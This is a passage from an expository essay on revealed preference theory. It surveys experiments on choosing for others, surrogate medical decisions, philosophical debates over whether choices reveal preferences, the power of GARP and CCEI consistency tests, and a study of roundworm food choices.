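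Ambuehl and colleagues also asked where the architects got their ideas about what was good for people. Architects who regretted their own impatience might assume that others had the same weakness and try to protect them from it, in which case the least patient architects would be the strictest. If they instead expected others to live up to the architects' own ideals, the most patient would be the strictest. The experimenters measured the architects' patience online several days earlier, with a different kind of question, so that the architects wouldn't match their answers just to look consistent. The more patient architects were stricter. Among those who removed options, the largest immediate payment they allowed fell by about €1 from the least patient architect to the most patient.

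In another part of the experiment, the architects had to choose a single option for the Chooser, so they could no longer avoid interfering. Patient architects again chose more patient options than impatient architects did, and this was just as true of those who had never removed an option from a menu. They had much the same views as the others about what was good for the Chooser but had been unwilling to impose them. An observer who saw only their menus might have thought they had no opinion.

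The architects also guessed what unrestricted Choosers would take, and they tended to expect others to choose as they themselves did. The least patient architects' guesses of how much Choosers would take immediately were about €1.30 higher than the most patient architects' guesses. As a result, patient architects more often underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect. Among architects who removed options, 30 percent of the most patient quarter made this mistake, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter.

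When patient people choose patient options for others, we can't tell from those choices alone whether they are applying their own ideals or guessing wrongly about what others want. Ambuehl and colleagues measured both patience and guesses, and found that the architects' guesses about the Choosers predicted the restrictions they imposed more strongly than the architects' own patience did. This is a correlation, and patience and guesses are hard to separate completely, but it shows why researchers studying choices for others should ask about beliefs as well.

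### Risks with other people's money and health

Most studies in which people choose for others concern risk. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 of these studies, with 7,576 participants, to see whether people take more risk for others than for themselves. They found no difference on average, but the average included both cases where people took more risk for others and cases where they took less.

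In choices about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out, people took more risk for others than for themselves, by 0.55 standard deviations. In medical choices they took less, by 0.27 standard deviations. For money there was no overall difference, but people took less risk for others when the choice was worded as one between losses, and perhaps slightly more when it was worded as one between gains.

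Other reviews reached different averages. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, found that people take slightly more risk for others, by 0.10 standard deviations. Pavel Atanasov, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found across 18 studies that people were more cautious for others, by 0.15 standard deviations overall and by 0.33 when losses were possible. These averages are small and depend on which studies a reviewer includes, so it makes little sense to ask whether people are bolder for others in general.

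Batteux and colleagues discuss several explanations for the more specific patterns. One is that people feel less strongly about outcomes that affect someone else. When choosing for themselves, people are usually cautious about gains and take more risk to avoid losses. If strong feelings cause both tendencies, both should weaken when the money belongs to someone else, which roughly matches the financial results. Another is that people do what others would approve of. Friends might admire someone for encouraging a shy person to ask for a date, but few would admire gambling with a patient's health.

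Beliefs about the recipient could produce similar results. A doctor who recommends a safer treatment than they would choose for themselves may think patients worry more about side effects than doctors do. An overall difference between choices for oneself and choices for others can't rule this out. To rule it out, the experimenter would also have to ask the doctor what they think the patient wants, or tell them what the patient wants.

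Experimenters can isolate the effect of a role's duties by changing only whether the chooser has to answer for the decision. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk with other people's money than with their own, but not when they were held accountable. Accountability tells the chooser nothing new about the recipient's tastes, so the change is hard to attribute to beliefs about them. Batteux and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors are more cautious for their patients than for themselves because they fear legal trouble.

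*Self-other differences in decision making under risk* (2018) gives evidence that people may avoid risk to avoid responsibility for a bad result. In two experiments, people choosing between possible gains were more cautious for others than for themselves, but not when both options were uncertain. If they had been cautious only because they believed others dislike risk, we might expect them to choose the less risky gamble for others too. A sure gain protects the chooser from blame in a way that neither gamble can. These experiments found more caution for others about gains, whereas the average in Batteux and colleagues' review leaned slightly toward less caution for others, so the effect may depend on the task.

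Individuals are not very consistent either. In the experiment in *Risk taking on behalf of others*, participants made three kinds of risky decision with their own money and with someone else's. They expected people to take more risk with other people's money than with their own, but the actual choices didn't show this. In a typical decision, about a third of participants took more risk for the other person and about a third took less. Only 3 percent took more risk for others in all three decisions or less risk in all three. Seeing someone gamble once with a friend's money therefore reveals little about how that person generally treats other people's money.

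Many of these studies used students or members of the public. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) studied people whose jobs involve deciding for others. The four experiments had 1,337 participants in Norway, including financial advisers at a trade union, leaders in local government and leaders at a hospital. They chose between a safe plan and a risky one in imaginary problems about pensions, layoffs or salaries. Some chose for themselves and others for a client or colleague. Everyone saw the problem twice, once with the results described as gains and once as losses.

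In all four experiments, people took more risk when the description mentioned losses. Choosing for someone else barely changed this effect, the amount of risk people took, or how emotional or analytical they said they had been. These results count against the idea that people become less emotional and more rational when they choose for others. Each experiment was large enough to detect the differences of about 0.7 standard deviations that earlier studies with similar problems had found, but too small to reliably detect a difference of 0.10, the average that Polman and Wu found. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody risked losing a real pension or being blamed for the loss.

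### What the patient would have wanted

Professionals can often ask their clients what they want, but relatives deciding for an unconscious patient usually can't. Under the *substituted judgment* standard, the relatives should choose the treatment the patient would have chosen if able. They are supposed to set aside their own tastes and even their opinion about what is best for the patient.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients who could still speak for themselves said which treatments they would want in various imaginary situations, and the people who would decide for them, their surrogates, tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them or when the two had discussed the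 patient's wishes beforehand.

Whether 68 percent accuracy is good depends on how much patients differ. If 70 percent of patients would refuse a treatment, a surrogate who knows nothing about the patient can be right 70 percent of the time by always predicting refusal. If patients are evenly split, the same strategy is right only half the time, so a surrogate who is right 68 percent of the time knows something about the person.

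These studies test beliefs about the patient's wishes, which are only one part of a real decision. A daughter may correctly predict that her father would refuse a ventilator and still ask the doctors to use one because she can't bear to lose him. Another daughter may make the same request because she wrongly thinks her father would want it, so only the first knowingly departs from the rule.

To tell the two apart, a researcher could ask each daughter three questions: what she would want for herself, what she thinks her father wants, and what she would request for him. Comparing her second answer with her father's own would show whether she understands his wishes. Comparing her second and third answers would show whether she intends to follow them. Her answer about herself would help show whether her mistakes come from assuming he is like her. It would be best to ask the questions at different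 times, as Ambuehl and colleagues did in studying patience, because people who answer them together may try to make their answers agree.

The father may also care about who decides, as well as about the treatment. He might refuse a ventilator if a doctor asked him, but be content for his daughter to choose one once he could no longer decide, because he wouldn't want her to have to live with having refused it. The studies would count her request as an error. Like the guest at the garden party, the father has a ranking that depends on who chooses, and asking what he would choose for himself doesn't reveal that.

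## Can revealed preference be defended if it does not describe a mind?

A hospital deciding how many ventilators to buy can ignore the difference between the two daughters. Both ask for a ventilator, and the hospital only needs to know how often relatives do so. The best defences of revealed preference start from cases like this, where knowing people's reasons wouldn't change our prediction of what they will do. The defences are weaker when we want to predict what people will choose from a new menu, in a new role, or after someone intervenes.

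*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) argues that economics as a whole needs only choices, so psychology and brain research can't refute it. Econlib (2006), an economics website, criticized the essay but accepted its premise that findings in one field can't contradict another field that is about something else. For example, a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. Similarly, if "she prefers tea" means only that she chooses tea over coffee, it remains true even if a brain scan shows that she gets no pleasure from tea.

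*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) makes a more modest case for leaving motives out. People act from habit, impulse, obligation or long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how people choose. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose minds presumably work differently from ours. A theory that makes no claims about the chooser's mind can cover all these cases.

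Consistency can also be meaningful for a chooser that has no mind. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, consider a robot that receives a menu and produces an option. Suppose it takes the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange, but takes the pear when there is no orange. If we offer it the orange first and, after it declines, the other two fruits, it will end up with the pear instead of the apple. A robot that satisfied alpha would end up with the same fruit either way. Sen could accept this, since he agreed that alpha describes a relation between choices and denied only that violating it is automatically a fault.

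### Patterns without motives

If preferring tea is just taking tea, it seems empty to say that someone took tea because they preferred it. Little answered, in a passage Thoma quotes, that a map of England explains the terrain even though the mapmakers used only the terrain to draw it. But preferences mapped from past choices are a poor guide to choices in new situations, unless those situations resemble the old ones.

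*A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2019) gives Little's idea a philosophical basis. On this view, we can explain facts by showing that many of them fit a few patterns, without naming a cause. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2024) argues that preferences understood as behaviour can also explain causally. They do this well when many different mental processes could produce the same behaviour, when we can't separate the person's preferences from the environment that produces the behaviour, and when that environment is an important cause. Commuters who switch to the fastest open road might be an example. Some check a map, some follow the car in front and some go by habit, but a road closure will redirect nearly all of them.

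The philosopher and economist Don Ross calls his version of the theory "neo-Samuelsonian". It applies to patterns of behaviour whether or not a single mind produces them. Suppose a couple shop together and their purchases satisfy GARP. An economist can construct a utility function for the household and use it to predict what they will buy when the price of bread rises, as long as they go on living as they do. But the function doesn't show what either would buy after a separation. To predict that, the economist would need to know who wanted what and how they settled their disagreements.

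Even one person's choices may not show how that person will respond to an intervention. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony believes nobody else will give, and he is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. If the organizers announce that everyone else has pledged money, Tony will probably contribute and Vince won't. We could predict this difference from Tony's regret, but not from their choices, which were the same.

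A defender could say that the two men were in different situations because they expected different things from their neighbours. Beck replies that this brings back the psychology the theory was supposed to avoid.

Beck also doubts that one choice can cause another in the way the theory would need. Someone who takes coffee over tea will usually also take a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If the preference for coffee is just the act of taking it, we could change the preference by guiding the person's hand to the tea. But they would presumably still want the coin toss for coffee, because whatever made them want coffee would still be there.

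### Payoffs in games

The British game theorist Ken Binmore has defended revealed preference in game theory, where each person's result depends on what others choose. Game theorists give each player a number, or payoff, for every possible result, and Binmore treats these payoffs as descriptions of consistent behaviour. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, explains how this works in the prisoner's dilemma. We ask what a prisoner would do if they knew that their partner was keeping quiet. If they would confess, we give confessing the higher payoff in that case. We do the same for the case where they know that their partner is confessing. If they would confess in both cases, Binmore concludes that a consistent prisoner will also confess without knowing what the partner does. He thinks it is nonsense to say that the prisoner confesses because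 confessing has the higher payoff, since we assigned that payoff on the basis of what the prisoner would do.

Lehtinen agrees that a player who really has these payoffs should confess, but objects to inferring the payoffs from how people play. A prisoner who already knows the partner's choice is playing a different game. Players choose between strategies, and a choice of strategy may not show which result they like best. In an example adapted from Lehtinen, one friend chooses between two neighbourhoods for dinner, each with a burger bar, and another friend then picks a restaurant in the chosen neighbourhood.

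| Where they eat | First friend's payoff | Second friend's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| French restaurant, on the hill | 3 | 2 |
| Thai restaurant, by the river | 2 | 4 |
| Burger bar, in either neighbourhood | 0 | 3 |

The first friend likes French food best. But the second friend would choose burgers on the hill, so the first friend picks the river and they eat Thai. An observer who took this as a preference for Thai over French food would wrongly predict where the first friend eats alone.

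In an example that Lehtinen takes from Hausman, Darcy must decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. He would most like her to accept, but he would rather not propose than be refused. She would refuse, so he doesn't propose. None of his choices could reveal that he would rather have her accept than refuse, because she makes that decision.

Binmore can reply that payoffs come from choices that people make, or would make, outside the game. Lehtinen accepts this as an account of what payoffs mean. But game theorists rarely run the necessary experiments, and the results may not carry over to the game. Outside the game, a prisoner would rather go free than spend two years in jail, but in the game, going free may mean betraying a loyal partner. We could ask the prisoner the right question only if we already knew that betrayal might matter to them.

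If we choose the payoffs after seeing what people did, we risk being able to explain any behaviour. The first friend reasoned backward from the second friend's choice, a method game theorists call backward induction. Binmore acknowledges that any behaviour in a finite game of this kind fits backward induction if we can choose the payoffs afterwards.

Binmore also recognizes that different motives can lead to the same play. About half of inexperienced players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. They may care about the other player, or they may be unconsciously following a social norm that works better when people meet repeatedly. Binmore prefers the second explanation because behaviour changes as players gain experience, so a utility function fitted to beginners predicts experienced players' choices badly. Checking whether behaviour changes with experience is a sensible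 test, but Lehtinen points out that an unconscious norm is as much a psychological hypothesis as concern for others.

### What a preference would have to be

Hausman instead holds that preferences in economics are *total subjective comparative evaluations*, a view that Beck and Thoma both discuss. They are total because, as he argued against Sen, preferences should reflect duties as well as tastes. They are comparative because they rank options, and subjective because they rank them as the person sees them. Together with beliefs and constraints, they determine what the person does. Hausman thinks economists need such preferences to predict unfamiliar choices. For example, someone's vote in the last election helps predict their vote between two new candidates only if we can infer something from it about the policies or people they favour.

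Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which scientists can't observe directly but treat as real and not just as shorthand for instrument readings. They call this view of preferences *mentalism* and contrast it with *behaviourism*, the view that preferences only redescribe behaviour. They identify a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of, so, as Beck points out, economists can accept mentalism and leave the details of the mind to psychologists. This weakens Thoma's case, because mentalism, like behaviourism, can cover many kinds of chooser.

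In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) rejects Hausman's account and argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. Thoma objects that the preferences in economic models are usually too detailed to be mental states. She imagines a flatmate who sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next. He explains this by supposing that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. To fit both choices into one ranking of her preferences, he has to include options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting" and "tea before a meeting". He may also have to include how much milk is left and who else is in the kitchen. Thoma doubts that people who reach for a coffee have formed attitudes to such specific options.

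In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends describing the options in whatever detail makes the choices consistent, and then asking which mental states best explain the pattern. The answer will often be simple, such as liking coffee.

Beck asks what would happen if the flatmate saw only mornings without meetings. A utility function that always puts coffee above tea would describe those mornings perfectly, but it would be wrong as a claim about what produces the choices, because a meeting would have changed them. Mentalism commits us to claims about what produces choices, and Beck counts this in its favour. The mentalist flatmate would be just as surprised by the tea as the behaviourist one, but would have had a reason to ask about the coffee beforehand.

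*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) allows some psychology by accepting a "limited mentalism" about the options. Without it, we might conclude that Romeo, who believed Juliet was dead, preferred death to a life with her. Beck reports two conditions that Thoma proposes for avoiding such mistakes. The description of an option must fit what the chooser believes about it, and it must include any feature the chooser perceives that would affect the choice.

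Beck objects that a feature makes a difference only because the chooser's motives respond to it, so looking for such features is looking for motives under another name. Thoma's position has some support here, because an experimenter can find out that meetings make people switch to tea without knowing why. But the experimenter can't predict from that result what the same people will drink when they have a sore throat.

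If we look for missing features only when choices break a consistency condition, we can also overlook features that matter. Lehtinen imagines someone who loathes milk but drinks two glasses at a dinner where refusing would offend the hosts. At the next dinner, the guest can manage only one glass. If we describe the options as "milk" and "no milk", the guest has chosen consistently, so we would not look further and would wrongly expect the guest to drink milk at home.

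### One ranking, two ways of choosing

Choices sometimes reveal more than a ranking. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who rules out any hotel if another on the list is cheaper and has more stars, then picks a favourite from the rest. Suppose this traveller likes the Seaview best, then the Harbour, then the Park. The Park is cheaper than the Seaview and has more stars. The Harbour is the cheapest and has the fewest stars. The traveller takes the Seaview when the only other hotel is the Harbour, but takes the Harbour once the Park is added. This breaks WARP. Yet an observer who suspects the rule can infer that the Park rules out the Seaview, and predict that the traveller will never take the Seaview from a list that includes the Park.

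In other cases, two procedures lead to the same choices. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who does the most moral thing available if it is moral enough, and otherwise does whatever suits them best. Suppose Rosa chooses how to spend her Saturdays this way. She thinks visiting her sick aunt is the most moral thing she could do, followed by helping at a food bank. Nothing else is moral enough, and among her other options she prefers the cinema to gardening. Leo, who also has a sick aunt, ranks these four activities in the same order by how much he enjoys them. Both satisfy every consistency condition, and the same ranking reproduces their choices.

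If a cousin is already visiting each aunt, Rosa may feel free to go to the food bank, while Leo will still visit. If we used the ranking to choose the Saturday each would enjoy most, we would send both to their aunts. That would be right for Leo, but Rosa might have a much better time at the cinema.

Rubinstein and Salant find a similar problem with *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Someone looking for a flat might take the first acceptable one the agent shows them, or the last one if none is acceptable. If we ignore the order and record every flat the person might take, the choices satisfy the stricter version of WARP, and all the acceptable flats rank equally. Yet the person might have loved one they never saw. If we record the order too, we can predict that they will take any acceptable flat the agent shows them first, but we still don't know which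 flat would make them happiest.

Economists also want to say when everyone could be better off, and choices may not show this. Rubinstein and Salant use a game that we can picture as two friends who have lost each other in a city. Each can go to the café or the station. Both would most like to meet at the café, but would rather meet at the station than not meet. If each expects the other at the station, they will both go there. Neither can reveal in this game that they would rather both be at the café, because neither controls where the other goes. We could ask them, or let one friend decide for both, but that friend would then be choosing in a new role. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics has content that no choice procedure can reveal, and that it already uses evidence other than choices.

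### What the defenders concede to Sen

Binmore thinks that Sen's dinner guest, who leaves the last apple, poses no problem for the theory. When choices seem inconsistent, he says, we should first ask whether we have modelled the problem properly. But as Lehtinen points out, we can't correct the model of the guest's choice without knowing something about etiquette. Binmore therefore relies on the kind of outside information that Sen said we need. He also agrees that a utility function that fits someone's choices "doesn't tell us why the behavior is consistent".

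Gul and Pesendorfer, Ross, and Vredenburgh can avoid Sen's complaint about motives because they don't use preferences to describe motives. Their approach works for predicting a household's shopping, but a preference in their sense is no evidence of what anyone cares about. Hausman, like Dietrich and List, uses preferences to describe minds, so all three accept Sen's point that choices alone are not enough to identify a person's preferences.

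Thoma concedes that we need to know what choosers believe about their options, but not that we need to know their motives. The polite guest's rude twin shares the guest's beliefs and choices but not the concern for manners. Under Thoma's conditions, we would describe the options in the same way for both and count both as consistent. That may be enough to predict what they will do at the next party, but it doesn't tell us that the twin is making a mistake.

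## How easily can a chooser without values pass?

The polite guest and the rude twin both like apples. Other choosers may not care about the options at all, and some of them pass the same tests. How much we can learn about a chooser's values from a pass depends on how likely the chooser was to pass without having any.

Suppose we offer someone every pair from a set of options and check whether any of the choices form a circle. If none do, a single ranking fits them all. Three options form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choice, and two of them are circles. Someone who flips a coin for each pair therefore passes 75 percent of the time. Ten options form 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which only 3,628,800 fit a ranking, one for each possible order of the ten options.

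The table gives the chance of passing for three kinds of chooser. The second kind has a real ranking but makes a mistake in one choice out of 20 on average.

| Options | Flips a coin | Has a ranking but slips | Takes whatever comes first in the alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 12% | 74% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 16% | 100% |

Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that a chooser flips coins, goes by alphabetical order, or follows a real ranking without ever slipping. If the chooser passes with three options, the probabilities become 27, 36 and 36 percent. If it passes with ten, it is almost certainly not flipping coins, and the other two explanations are at 50 percent each. They would stay there however many options we added, so even a long test that rules out noise can't distinguish a real ranking from a rule that ignores what the options are.

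A perfect record can even be evidence against ordinary preferences. With ten options, the alphabetical chooser is about six times as likely to pass as the person who slips. If an adult passed, we would still guess that they had preferences, because hardly anyone chooses fruit alphabetically. But we know that from experience with people, not from the test, and we may know much less about the habits of an unfamiliar kind of chooser.

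A different test, writing the menu in French, could expose the alphabetical rule. The chooser would go from taking the apple first to taking it last, because *pomme* comes after *orange* and *poire*. The test wouldn't expose a machine that sorts fruit by weight, since it would pick the same fruit in any language.

Some researchers instead report how often, among sets of three options, a chooser such as a language model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The baseline is 25 percent, which is the average for a coin-flipper on a test of any length.

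### Random shoppers

Prices and budgets can make shoppers' purchases look orderly even if the shoppers have no preferences. The economist Gary Becker showed this in his 1962 article *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*.

Suppose bread and cheese each cost 1, and many buyers each have 100 to spend. Each buyer spends it all on a random combination of the two, with every affordable split equally likely. On average they buy 50 of each. Then the price of bread rises to 2, and each buyer's budget rises to 150, so that they can still just afford 50 of each. They now buy an average of 37.5 loaves and 75 cheeses. They have switched away from bread, as demand theory predicts. The averages also satisfy WARP, since the new combination would have cost 112.5 at the old prices, more than the 100 each buyer had.

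The individual buyers are much less orderly. Someone who bought 50 of each the first time has a one in three chance of violating WARP by buying more than 50 loaves the second time. In a simulation in Peck's *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* (2004), 4 of the 14 random buyers listed bought less of a good when its price fell from 2 to 1, but average purchases across the whole group rose from 23 to 43.

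Peck also points out that the average buyer spends half the budget on each good, as someone would to maximize the number of loaves multiplied by the number of cheeses. An economist who saw only the averages could infer this utility function, though it describes none of the buyers.

Becker got a similar result for buyers who try to keep buying what they bought before. When the price of a good rises, some of them can no longer afford to do this and have to buy less of that good. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) quotes Becker's conclusion that households behave as if they were rational and also as if they were irrational, because the main evidence for the first claim supports the second equally well.

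Becker meant this as a defence of standard economics, which could still predict markets even if it was wrong about people. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) replies that the argument undermines welfare economics. If demand would look the same whether or not people bought what they liked, we can't use demand to work out how much they benefited from their purchases.

The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had taken prices as given, and that aimless buyers couldn't explain how prices reach the right level. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) answers with a later experiment by Gode and Sunder, who replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. As long as the programs had to stay within their budgets, prices soon moved close to the level that theory predicts for rational traders.

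### How demanding is the test?

Becker's result is about averages, but a single random buyer will probably fail GARP if we observe enough of their choices. We can therefore use random buyers to find out how demanding a test is. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring a test's *power* as the probability that random choices would fail it.

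The buyer in the example spent 10 on bread and cheese at prices of 2 and 1, then another 10 at prices of 1 and 2. A random buyer with these budgets violates WARP only by buying more than 3⅓ loaves when bread costs 2 and more than 3⅓ cheeses when cheese costs 2. Each has a probability of one third, so both happen one time in nine, which gives the test a power of 11 percent. Passing it is therefore very weak evidence that a buyer isn't choosing at random.

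If one budget is so much larger than the other that the two never cross, the test has no power, because the buyer can't violate GARP. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, note that yearly household spending data come close to this. Incomes tend to grow from year to year while relative prices stay fairly steady, so households have few chances to violate GARP.

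The German economist Reinhard Selten suggested a measure, *predictive success*, that combines a test's difficulty with its results. It is the share of people whose choices fit a theory minus the share of possible choices that the theory allows. For GARP, researchers usually take the second share to be the proportion of random choosers who pass. If everyone passes a test that nobody could fail, the score is 100 percent minus 100 percent, or zero.

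Andreoni and colleagues give the figures we need for two experiments. In the first, by Andreoni and Miller, students shared tokens. In the second, people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it.

| Experiment | Random choosers who pass | Participants who passed | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tokens | 25% | 91% | 66 points |
| Risky prizes | 9% | 56% | 47 points |

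If everyone had passed the bread and cheese test, its score would be only 11 points. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, describe the problem as how to distinguish a triumph for economic theory from a test so easy that almost any behavior passes. When they applied Selten's measure to a large survey of Spanish consumers, they found that it could radically change their view of how well the theory had done.

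Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the usual burden of proof. They assume that a consumer buys at random, and give up this assumption only if a random buyer would be unlikely to produce the same record of purchases. Economists usually assume that a consumer maximizes utility until the purchases show otherwise, which favours the theory when there are few purchases to check.

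Few people shop by choosing uniformly at random from the whole budget, so buyers who do are an odd standard of comparison. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also create imaginary choosers by combining choices that different participants made. Suppose two people face the same two budgets and neither violates GARP. If we take the first choice from one person and the second from the other, the combination may violate it. With two people and two budgets, up to a quarter of the possible combinations do. But if everyone chooses far from the point where the budgets cross, no combination will violate GARP, and the test has no power for these people, even if it would detect a random buyer. Hjertstrand (2021), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, considers buyers who spend only part of their money at random.

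All these methods test whether choices are better than noise, so a buyer who follows a mechanical rule will always pass. Someone who puts half of every budget into each good, without looking at what the goods are, maximizes the same function as Becker's average buyer and can never fail GARP. Someone who spends everything on whichever good comes first in the alphabet can never fail it either. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's random buyer as the alternative to rational choice, and argues that the "as if" defence of the theory is weak and has badly influenced how researchers design such experiments.

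### Scoring the failures

Many people fail GARP only slightly, so researchers often report a score instead of a pass or a fail. The most common score is the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which Sydney Afriat introduced in the 1970s. To calculate it, we multiply every budget by the same fraction before comparing purchases, so that a purchase is revealed preferred only to bundles that fit within the reduced budget. The CCEI is the largest fraction that leaves no violations. A record that satisfies GARP scores 1.

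The buyer who violated WARP with bread and cheese spent 10 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 8. If we count only 90 percent of each budget, or 9, the other bundle is still cheaper both times, so the contradiction remains. At 80 percent, the reduced budget equals the other bundle's cost of 8, so neither purchase is strictly revealed preferred to the other. The buyer's CCEI is therefore 0.8.

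A CCEI of 0.8 doesn't always mean that someone wasted 20 percent of their money, though researchers often describe it that way. This buyer did waste 20 percent, since the same bundles could have been bought for 16 instead of 20. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example in which the waste is larger. A consumer spends 1 on each of two occasions. The bundle bought second would have cost 0.5 on the first occasion, and the bundle bought first would have cost 0.8 on the second. Removing either link breaks the circle, and the second takes less shrinking to remove, so the CCEI is again 0.8. Buying the bundles in the opposite order would have cost 1.3 instead of 2, a saving of 35 percent.

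*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index and treats its interpretation as straightforward. On this view, a score of 0.8 means that some utility function fits the purchases approximately, in that the consumer could never have done better by that function while spending less than 80 percent of what they spent. Echenique accepts this wording but points out that it isn't what most people mean by waste.

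It is also hard to say what score is good enough. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, for what he called sentimental reasons. According to figures from Andreoni and colleagues, 41 percent of random choosers would reach 0.95 in the token experiment, though only 25 percent would satisfy GARP exactly. The random choosers' average score is 0.88, so a CCEI that seems high may be no better than chance.

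Comparing two people's scores can also mislead. Echenique imagines that Alice and Bob each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice acts on the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Alice is steadier, but both score 0.8 because the index depends only on the worst violation.

### Do people get the same score twice?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues measured the quality of people's decisions by how closely their choices fit a consistent ranking. If decision quality is a lasting trait, someone who scores well today should also score well next month.

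In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) checked how reliable people's rationality scores are, using eight datasets from more than 1,600 people. In their own experiments, people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend. Their reliability measure would be 1 if all the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people, and they counted anything under 0.5 as poor.

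In the first experiment, 53 people made 20 choices and then did the task again. The reliability of the CCEI was between 0.28 and 0.63, depending on whether people chose with a diagram, a slider or a list. In a second experiment with 148 people and 40 choices, it was between 0.43 and 0.52. People who did well with one version of the task often didn't do well with another, and the reliability across versions was at most 0.41. When 97 of the participants came back about five months later, their new scores matched their old ones about as well as two scores from the same day matched each other.

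More than 90 percent of simulated random choosers failed the first test and nearly all failed the second, so the tests were not too easy. Careless mistakes don't seem to be the explanation either. Nitsch and colleagues let the returning participants revise some of their choices, and this made them neither more consistent nor more reliable. They think the main reason is that people's scores differ too little. Most participants scored well, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The group's average score predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as that person's own earlier score did.

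That can't be the whole explanation. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* found no correlation between people's CCEIs in two parts of an experiment, even though the scores varied a good deal from person to person. In the same study, the correlation was 0.30 for the Houtman–Maks index, which counts how many of someone's choices can fit together without a violation. One bad choice can greatly lower a CCEI but lowers the Houtman–Maks index by only one.

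So these experiments give good evidence that most people don't choose at random, but weak evidence about which of them are more consistent. Nitsch and colleagues also asked participants how they decided. In the second experiment, 43 percent said they tried to share the money fairly, and 29 percent said they tried to maximize the total. Anyone who stuck to either aim would get a perfect score, and so would someone who put half of every budget on each side just to finish sooner.

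## What does it show when an animal or a simple organism passes or fails?

Someone who always spends half the budget on each of two options passes GARP without comparing them, and an animal could do the same by moving its head evenly from side to side. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with only 302 neurons, swings its head this way as it crawls and feeds on bacteria. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested these worms and found no violations of GARP. They also studied how the worms produced their choices, so we can compare the test result with the process behind the choices.

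### Paying in swallows

Katzen and colleagues treated a worm's muscular effort as money. The worm eats by contracting its throat, and each contraction, or *pump*, takes in about the same volume of liquid. If the liquid contains twice as many bacteria, the worm needs half as many pumps to get the same amount of food, which is like halving the food's price.

The researchers clamped each worm by the middle in a tiny channel where two streams of liquid ran side by side, leaving its head free to swing between them. One stream carried bacteria on which worms grow quickly, and the other carried bacteria on which they grow more slowly. Electrodes recorded every pump of the worm's throat, and a camera showed which stream the head was in. Each pump could take in only one of the foods, so eating more of one meant eating less of the other. By changing the density of the bacteria, the researchers created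 seven budgets that differed in how much of each food a pump delivered.

The worms responded to food density much as shoppers respond to prices. When a given amount of a food took 1 percent more pumps to eat, they ate about 2 percent less of it. They preferred the better food when both were equally dense, but used most of their pumps on the other when the better food was very dilute. Their average choices satisfied GARP whether or not they had spent the previous day with both foods. A utility function that economists often use for human consumers also fit the averages well.

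But each of these averages combined about 15 different worms. Each worm faced only one of the seven budgets, for 12 minutes, because a longer meal might have changed its preferences. So no worm made two choices that could have contradicted each other.

The seven budgets were also an easy test. Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choices would pass it 87 percent of the time, but would pass only 6 percent of the time with a set of 11 budgets that researchers often use for people. The researchers didn't test worms on those 11 budgets, but they used the results from the first seven to predict the worms' choices, and the predicted choices passed at least 98 percent of the time.

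### How a swinging head satisfies GARP

The predicted choices could hardly have failed the consistency test. To see why, suppose a worm pumps 100 times on each of two days, and the density of the foods changes between them.

| Day | Better food per pump | Other food per pump | Share of pumps on the better food that a violation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 unit | 2 units | More than two thirds |
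| Second | 2 units | 1 unit | Less than one third |

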